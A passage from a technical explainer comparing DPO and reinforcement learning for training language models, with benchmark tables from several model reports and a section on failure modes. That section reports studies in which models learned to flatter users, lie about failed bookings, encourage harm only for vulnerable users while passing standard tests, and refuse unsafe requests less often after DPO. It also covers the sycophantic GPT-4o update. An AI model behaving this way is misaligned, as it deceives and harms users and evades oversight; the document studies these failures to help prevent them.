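| Offline DPO | Policy, with stored reference probabilities | Once, before training | 2 |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | At every update | 2 |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | At every update | The whole group |
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value model | At every update or every few | All that it samples |

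Online DPO loses most of the simplicity that made DPO popular because, like GRPO, it needs the reward model and the machines that generate responses to be available during training. Its updates still use less memory than GRPO's. With eight responses of 500 tokens each, GRPO computes gradients over 4,000 tokens per prompt, while DPO computes them over only the 1,000 tokens in one preference pair.

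Generation usually takes the larger share of compute. In the general-instruction runs of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, full-length online training requires responses to 48,000 prompts, counting repeats, while offline training requires responses to only 1,000. This difference matters more when responses are longer. In *Aletheia*, where the models could write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, moving from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised GRPO's compute per update almost fivefold and DPO's by only a fifth. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO's training compute at four to eight times that of simpler methods. The true ratio depends on response length and on how often a developer reuses the responses.

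No method is reliably stable. DPO can diverge suddenly, and GRPO was less stable when its loss was divided by response length. The original GRPO algorithm includes this division, which weakens the gradients from long answers.

In mathematics, the policy's entropy also fell sharply during training with both online DPO and GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves little to compare or reinforce. Adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards higher entropy did not reliably solve this. Entropy fell less on general instructions, perhaps because a reward model's graded scores leave room for gradual improvement.

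### Conditions that favour each method

Offline DPO on the policy's own responses suits developers who cannot generate text during training, or whose responses are so long that repeated generation would use most of the budget. The results from *Aletheia* suggest that developers lose less by using offline DPO when the model is larger. They can also inspect the whole dataset before training, which is harder when the pairs change at every step.

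Semi-online DPO is a sensible first choice for general instructions if there is enough compute to generate responses during training. It performed about as well as GRPO with the same reward model and is easier to run than online DPO. But the evidence comes mainly from one model family and one reward model, so a short trial of semi-online DPO and GRPO is worthwhile before a large run.

The case for RL is stronger when the size of a score is reliably informative, as it may be with a calibrated reward model or a test that measures how much of a task a response completes. RL is also preferable for small policies that fail to learn from fixed data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends PPO when the preference data cover too few of the relevant responses, or when the policy needs to explore beyond them. Sampling new pairs from the policy gives DPO part of the same benefit.

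A weak reward model is a reason to avoid both RL against it and DPO on pairs it labels. If the human comparisons are between responses similar to those the policy would write, DPO can train on them directly. Otherwise, collecting human comparisons of the policy's own responses would improve the reward model for either method.

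## Using DPO and reinforcement learning in one pipeline

Many developers train a model with DPO and RL, one after the other, and score the responses differently at each stage. Scores may come from a trained reward model, an LLM judge or an automatic checker, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Developers call RL with an automatic checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reports often blur the differences between these scorers. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists an LLM judge among its "verifiers", although nobody can verify the judge's grade for an open-ended reply.

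Two model families from 2024 set the pattern for these pipelines. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, used it to pick the best of several sampled responses as SFT examples, and then ran DPO on the human comparisons. It ran this cycle six times. Ai2 trained Tulu 3 with SFT, then DPO on pairs labelled by an LLM judge, and then RL on tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for Ai2's next models. In image generation too, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that developers have settled on combining DPO with GRPO.

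### What scores the responses in recent pipelines

The table compares Olmo 3 with LLM-jp-4 (the Japanese models by Liu, Kawahara and colleagues) and with the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). It also includes the small mathematics model from *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Order after the first SFT or distillation | What labels the DPO pairs | What rewards RL |
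|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, RL | Nothing: a large model's response always beats a small model's | Checkers, with an LLM judge for chat |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | RL, online DPO | Trained reward model | Known answers, then an LLM judge |
| Limite 1B | DPO, RL, SFT, RL | Nothing: reuses Olmo 3 pairs | Checker |
| Trinity Large | RL | No DPO stage | Checkers, with a trained reward model for other prompts |
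| Mellum 2 | RL | No DPO stage | Checkers |
| LLM-jp-4 | DPO | LLM judge | No RL stage |

Only Ministral 3 uses a trained reward model to label DPO pairs. The Mellum 2 team trained no reward model because every prompt had a checkable answer and noise in a learned score could have dominated the training signal. Trinity Large had only a short RL stage because pretraining took most of the available computing time. Its recipe therefore reflects limited computing time and is not evidence that leaving out DPO works better.

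### Using one reward model at every stage

A single reward model can choose the best samples for SFT, label pairs for DPO and then provide the reward for RL. This avoids training several reward models, but it applies the same preferences at all three stages.

In the earlier three-response example, C has the highest score and starts with a probability of 0.2. If SFT trains the model to imitate the best of four samples, C's probability rises to 0.59. DPO with soft labels and β at 1 would then raise it to 0.81 at the optimum. RL with the same β, starting from the DPO model as its new reference, would raise it to 0.92.

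In theory, a second stage with the same reward model only lowers β, as in iterative DPO with an updated reference model, so RL alone with β at 0.5 would give the same final policy. In practice the second stage may still help, because RL uses fresh responses and the size of the score. But if C scores high because of an error in the reward model, each stage makes the policy produce C more often. A different scorer for the second stage adds new information and makes it less likely that both stages reward the same mistake.

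### What DPO adds before RL

Olmo 3 Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For their DPO stage, Ai2 took 200,000 prompts and used another developer's model, Qwen3, to generate the responses, with the 32-billion-parameter version writing the chosen response to each prompt and the 0.6-billion-parameter version writing the rejected one. RL then used about 105,000 prompts. Checkers scored responses to mathematics, code and precise-instruction prompts, while an LLM judge graded chat responses from 0 to 1.

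Ai2 tested the DPO stage by running 1,000 steps of RL on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
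| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Adding DPO before RL raised the final average by 2.2 points. RL added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it, so the gains from DPO and RL are nearly additive. *Olmo 3* describes RL as bringing greater improvements after DPO, but in these averages the final score was higher while the gain from RL itself was slightly smaller.

Each result comes from one training run. Based on how much Ai2's scores varied when it tested the same model repeatedly, chance in testing would shift these averages by only about 0.2 points. Scores could vary more between repeated training runs.

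The benefit depended on the task. On tests where RL did not improve scores, such as the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the DPO model kept its lead throughout RL. When RL trained the tested skill directly, as with IFEval, both models ended up with about equal scores.

DPO may also help RL by making correct answers more common. GRPO provides no learning signal when every response in a group is wrong. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 57%. Ai2 found that the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, even though its responses were less random.

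Comparing good and bad responses was essential. In a test on a development version of the model, further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. No reward model labelled these pairs, so the test does not show whether pairs made from reward model scores would prepare a policy for RL equally well.

The closest evidence comes from Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. Ai2 raised its average score after DPO from 57.6 to 60.4 by adding pairs graded by GPT-4.1 to pairs made from a large and a small model. The GPT-4.1-graded pairs were less useful at first because nearly all the responses came from strong models. When Ai2 included weaker models and used the lowest-graded response as the rejected one, the average with GPT-4.1-graded pairs alone rose from 55.4 to 57.4.

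A DPO model with lower scores can be a better starting point for RL. Ai2 trained one version of Olmo 3 Instruct on chat pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This version gave shorter answers and scored lower after DPO, particularly in mathematics, but did better after RL. Ai2 suggests this was because RL capped the 7-billion-parameter model's responses at 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit more useful reasoning within the limit.

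### DPO after RL

RL can also undo some of DPO's gains. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model at each training stage, including a longer RL run that Ai2 released as Olmo 3.1.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| RL, 750 steps | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
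| RL, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

The longer run greatly improved mathematics and instruction following, but the chat score fell back to its level before DPO, even though an LLM judge rewarded good chat responses throughout. The 7-billion-parameter Think model had no such loss, so the problem isn't inevitable.

Mistral trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 in the opposite order. After SFT, it ran GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems with known answers, then on general prompts. For the general prompts, an LLM judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. Mistral ran online DPO last, to improve conversation and match users' preferences.

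The reward model for this last stage is pairwise: it takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. The policy generates two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and Mistral removes the reasoning before the reward model compares them. Mistral then calibrates the predicted probability and uses it as a soft label in the loss. Any response that gets stuck in an endless loop loses automatically, regardless of the reward model's prediction.

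According to *Ministral 3*, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. This supports using fresh pairs but does not show whether to use them before or after RL. Developers who put DPO last should retest the model on mathematics and code, because DPO could weaken those skills as RL weakened Olmo's chat ability.

### When the DPO stage gives mixed results

Prignano and colleagues used Olmo's mathematics pairs to train Limite, a 1-billion-parameter model that had first been trained to imitate a larger model's solutions. They made one pass through about 18,000 pairs. Their loss averages the implicit reward over a response's tokens instead of summing it, so that length alone doesn't affect it. Because of this averaging, their β of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.001 in standard DPO for a 5,000-token response.

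Next came RL with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives accuracy and average response length.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After first RL run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.7%, 24,219 tokens | 83.5%, 32,800 | 87.5%, 19,502 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4%, 35,037 | 76.2%, 42,709 | 80.7%, 26,973 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2%, 39,323 | 52.3%, 49,517 | 65.3%, 30,540 |
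| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1%, 40,908 | 15.4%, 65,128 | 25.1%, 34,097 |

DPO raised scores on three of the seven benchmarks and lowered them on the other four, for an average change of −0.3 points. RL then raised all seven scores, by 8.4 points on average.

Response length probably explains some of the drops in accuracy. The accuracy tests cut responses off at 61,440 tokens, but the DPO model's responses on ArXivMath averaged 65,128 tokens with a higher limit, so many of its answers in the tests must have been incomplete. Ai2 had found that larger models tend to write longer responses than smaller ones, so pairs of this kind can teach a policy to write more, even when the loss averages over tokens.

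These scores come from a single sequence of training stages, with no comparison run that went straight from imitation to RL, so it is unclear whether DPO made the later RL gains possible or merely delayed them.

A second RL run brought no improvement on average. Prignano and colleagues then returned to SFT, using solutions to problems in the model's weakest areas, and averaged the parameters from before and after this training to preserve what the model had learned from RL. A third RL run, this time with a value model, added another 2.7 points, which they attribute to both the better starting point and the value model.

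### Ada-RS: one sampler for DPO or RL

DPO and RL can also share the step that selects training responses. In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) built a sampler that can supply either method. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a shopping assistant that looks up products and accounts, and wanted it to reason at length only when this helped. They applied DPO and RL separately to the same starting model, not one after the other.

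The score comes from an automatic check and a length penalty, without a learned reward model:

reward = correct (1 or 0) − α × share of samples that are correct × number of sentences of reasoning

The penalty is larger on easy prompts, where most samples are correct. For DPO, the sampler then accepts each possible pair with probability exp( (gap − largest gap) / β_rs ), where β_rs controls how selective it is. This resembles RSO, but it accepts or rejects pairs instead of single responses.

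Suppose α is 0.01, β_rs is 0.1 and four of six responses are correct. A correct response without reasoning scores 1, and a correct one with ten sentences of reasoning scores 0.93. Because the other two responses are wrong, the largest gap in score is about 1, so the sampler almost never accepts a pair of two correct responses, and the model learns to prefer correct answers. On an easier prompt, where all six responses are correct, the longer response scores 0.90. The gap of 0.10 may then be the largest available, in which case the sampler always accepts the pair and the model learns to be brief.

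The RL branch used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a sampler that kept every response scoring above its group's average and usually dropped those well below it.

| Method | β_rs | Correct tool calls | Average output, tokens | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 84.1% | 237 | 50.6% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 89.2% | 88 | 6.1% |
| DPO | near 0 | 90.0% | 87 | 13.0% |
| DAPO | 1 | 86.3% | 152 | 6.7% |
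| DAPO | 0.1 | 88.0% | 82 | 4.2% |

Stricter sampling improved both methods, and their best results were similar. The test had 2,510 tool calls, so a difference of 1 or 2 points between DPO and DAPO could be due to chance. DPO was most accurate with β_rs near 0, where the sampler keeps only the pairs with the largest gap. So the ordinary rule of pairing the highest score with the lowest did as well as random acceptance, using 12,000 pairs instead of 53,000.

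The DPO runs in the table had an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without it, accuracy at a β_rs of 0.1 fell to 63.8% and the model reasoned every time. This term mattered more than the choice of β_rs.

### OffSeeker: offline pairs instead of RL

RL can be expensive for research agents, which search the web many times before answering, because every new attempt involves more searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent and paid about $350 for searches. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would have cost more than $1,000, so search fees were probably the smaller expense.

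They trained the released agent, OffSeeker, offline instead. After SFT on 33,000 successful research sessions, the model attempted each task in a set several times. An LLM judge scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

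Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of this training at zero, but making the pairs required searches. Four pairs per task took at least 21,000 attempts, which would cost around $140 at the GRPO trial's rate. A developer pays this only once, though, and can reuse the pairs in later experiments.

The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that another team trained with RL.

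| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1 to 4 points, and each agent led on three benchmarks. OffSeeker shows that a capable agent doesn't need online RL. But the two agents learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't show what RL would have added to OffSeeker, or that DPO can replace everything RL offers. Results that Zhou and colleagues collected from other teams suggest that the gain from RL varies widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, RL raised the score of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but the score of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7 to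 15.1.

### Choosing an order

If every task has a checkable answer, SFT followed by RL is the simplest plan and needs no reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that developers often skip preference training for such tasks. It also stresses that RL cannot reinforce an answer the model never gives. Before starting RL, the team can sample eight responses to each of a few hundred problems. If most problems have no correct response, the team should improve the SFT data or try DPO first. DPO is also limited, since *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training as reweighting behaviour already within the model's reach.

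When only some tasks are checkable, a reward model can label DPO pairs for the open-ended prompts, while a checker provides the reward for RL on the others. The Olmo ablation supports running DPO first. If chat quality then falls during RL, the team can stop RL earlier or add a short round of online DPO at the end, as Mistral did. The team can also use both scorers in a single RL stage, as in Trinity Large, but this requires a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes.

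If none of the tasks have checkable answers, DPO and RL would both depend on the same reward model, so the team should normally choose one method and use the savings to collect new human comparisons.

A small budget is a reason to stop after DPO, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. RL for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 15 days, or six after Ai2 improved its software. RL for the 32-billion-parameter model used 28 eight-GPU machines, 20 to generate responses and eight for training.

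A team able to run RL can test whether DPO should come first on its own tasks by starting two short RL runs, one from the SFT model and one from the DPO model. Ai2 judged its RL datasets by the trend over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and a trial of that length should show whether the DPO model keeps its lead. Both runs should have the same response limit, and the team should count how many answers reach that limit so that it doesn't mistake cut-off answers for a loss of ability.

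## How the procedure fails and how to detect it

Training can go wrong even while the loss falls and the reward model's score rises. The cause can be errors in the reward model, the DPO loss, or the feedback used to train the reward model.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

In over-optimisation, the policy's responses keep scoring higher on the reward model but stop getting better, and may eventually get worse. Measuring this directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 90,000 pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the responses with both reward models.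 The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped, but training for four passes on the same data didn't.

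For best-of-n, a standard formula gives the most that the divergence can be:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's samples that a response beats. For an ordinary sample, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n samples, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives the formula. The KL divergence is about 1.2 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at n = 8 and 3.2 at n = 64.

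*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, because the exact divergence is smaller when responses repeat. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best of 64 samples is almost always C, which the reference model gives 20% of the time. The divergence is then about log 5, or 1.6, which is half of what the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also shows the divergence levelling off in numerical examples as the number of samples grows.

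The bound applies only to the chosen responses in a dataset. The policy that DPO trains on them can move much further, because a loss with hard labels has no minimum. PPO also moved much further than best-of-n for the same gain in quality, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings.

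Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would only slow the rise in quality. A fall in quality therefore suggests that the errors are unusually large or systematic among the highest-scoring responses.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO can over-optimise even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak KL constraints did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. A 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once. IPO, the loss that held up best, aims for a fixed implicit reward gap instead of an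 ever larger one.

The training log was little help in detecting the failure, because neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Developers should therefore save checkpoints during each pass over the data, not only at the end of a round. These policies learned from human labels, and using a reward model to label the pairs adds that model's errors to the problem.

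Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the useful amount of divergence to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theory, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the gain cannot exceed what picking the best of those 2M would bring. The divergence K also limits the gain. Together the limits are

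gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds 2.3 nats to the useful divergence. If p is 1, it raises the maximum gain by only about 11%.

The test of this theory used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each reward model selected the best of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest one, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M fitted far worse, at 57.1%. The experiment selected among existing samples and did not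 train a policy. Because p is unknown in practice, the theory shows how the safe divergence grows with more data but not its value.

### Recovering from over-optimisation

New comparisons of the latest policy's responses reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts, and they retrained the reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

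The best results came from training the reward model on all comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model each round. When a round continued from an over-optimised policy, quality did not recover. In iterative DPO, errors also carry over through the reference model, and *TPMM-DPO* warns that over-optimisation does not depend on β alone. Restarting loses some progress from earlier rounds, but it is safer when quality has already fallen.

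Developers can also combine several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, they found no clear gain over using the latest model alone, but with 160 million, the average came close to retraining on all the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead changes the DPO loss, reweighting old pairs to account for changes in the policy. This kept divergence low even with a weak KL constraint, but the results were judged by a gold reward model rather than by people.

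### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make the chosen response less probable even as the loss falls. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.4 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.2. After training, the probabilities are 0.2 for the chosen response, 0.02 for the rejected one and 0.78 for the rest. The chosen response is now ten times as probable as the rejected one, so with β at 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. But the policy now usually gives one of the other responses, which were never compared with anything.

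Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more probable. Displacement can be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

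Similar pairs make displacement more likely because of how a language model scores words. A word's score is the dot product of the hidden state, a vector representing the text so far, and the word's own vector. A higher score makes the word more probable. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If these two vectors are similar, their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated word.

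For example, suppose the lists are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), which matches "Yes" better than it matches "No". Moving the hidden state from (2, 2) to (2, 4) changes the probabilities as follows:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.11 | 0.50 |

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let h₁ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response's tokens, and h₂ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

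CHES = h₁ · h₂ − h₁ · h₁

where the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Counting how much of the text differed did not predict displacement.

The most serious case used almost the same procedure as this one. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the policy and marked a refusal as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the better one. For more than 70% of prompts, both were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma model. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

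Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and made the models refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more did not. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen response's probability, also prevented the fall but increased refusals less. Discarding 85% or more of the data is wasteful. A minimum reward gap cannot replace the CHES filter, though, because two refusals can have very different reward scores. For safety prompts, a simpler rule is to keep only pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies.

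Falling probabilities are not always a sign of trouble. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's typical responses. In their experiments, win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less probable, and declined only later. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses also lose probability on held-out pairs. A developer who sees a fall should sample new responses and check what has replaced the old ones.

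### Length, formatting and agreement

A mild bias in the reward model can become a strong pattern in the pairs. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with response length, and the lengths of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If scores and lengths are both normally distributed, the highest-scoring of eight responses is on average about 85 tokens longer than the lowest-scoring one. With 64 responses, the difference is about 140 tokens.

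Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, and more when training held the policy close to the reference model. A large β, which holds the policy close, therefore doesn't protect against length bias. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest feature of the chosen responses. Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss raised length-adjusted win rates, but quality still rose and then fell as the policy diverged further from the reference model. At low divergence, the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO.

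Limiting the difference in length within each pair, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, removes the bias from the data more directly, but it also discards pairs in which the longer answer was better because it contained more information. A bias towards lists, headings and bold text can spread in the same way, and a developer can check for it by counting how often each appears in the chosen and rejected responses.

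Agreement with the user is harder to count, but a developer can test whether the reward model favours it. One way is to take questions with known answers and measure the reward gap between a correct response and a mistaken one. The developer then adds a sentence in which the user states the mistaken view, and scores both responses again. If the gap shrinks or reverses, the reward model favours agreement. Balancing the comparison data helps only if its labellers can tell when the user is wrong.

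### Learning to manipulate simulated users

People sometimes approve of responses that deceive or harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users, mostly played by the same kind of model. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Each training round used conversations with the latest policy.

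The starting model had been through safety training, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence, the model encouraged them. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It left out the risks when users were unsure about doing something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

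Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged harm only with them, giving everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), this policy looked the same as the starting model.

Two remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when as much as 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, although the models did better on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with GPT-4o-mini before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

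El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages, and the policy learned to imitate the one most of them preferred. This is rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT that doesn't train on the rejected responses. In a second version, the policy also learned to predict the audience's written reasons. The table gives the results of this second version, with win rates measured against the untrained model. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o found each behaviour in about 1,000 messages.

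| Task and behaviour | Win rate, Qwen 3 | Win rate, Llama 3.1 | Behaviour before and after, Qwen 3 | Behaviour before and after, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 55.9% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 54.9% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 54.9% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 52.4% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
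| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 52.4% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

El and Zou's results only loosely support the trade-off they describe between success and honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation. Some large relative increases also come from very small counts. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation, for example, is a change from about nine messages to 13. The clearest result is the near tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts.

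### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Real users' feedback contributed to a similar failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

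OpenAI trains these models with RL on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by Simon Willison, was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. Without a controlled comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

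*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because automatic tests found no problem and users in a live trial liked the new version. The live trial had the same weakness as the training signal because both measured what pleased users at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

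### Whether the feedback or the training method is at fault

Williams and colleagues argue that the root cause is imperfect feedback, which a stronger training method would only exploit more effectively. In preliminary tests, a method that imitates highly rated responses gave similar results to KTO. The other cases fit this view. Rejection fine-tuning and RL also produced responses that pleased at the cost of honesty, and training Meta's chatbot on P[Love] did the same by teaching it needless goodbyes. If a reward model scores flattery highly, RL against that model and DPO on pairs it labels will both teach flattery.

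None of these four cases used DPO, but developers already apply it to simulated users. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had a policy talk to simulated people and paired responses that led to better endings with responses that led to worse ones (*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*). They then trained a reward model on those pairs and used it to label more. In one task, a good ending was a larger donation to charity, up to $2. They report that DPO increased engagement. But a donation label rewards pressure or false claims as much as honest persuasion if the simulated person gives more in response.

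The training method still affects how much harm results. For example, stopping training earlier limits over-optimisation. Better feedback is necessary but not enough, because likelihood displacement is a fault of the DPO loss itself and can occur even when every label is right.

Comparing responses only within the same conversation doesn't prevent targeting either. A reward model that takes the conversation as input can learn that dependent users prefer encouragement, and score encouraging responses to them higher. Adding a description of the user, as in the persona experiments, could make this easier.

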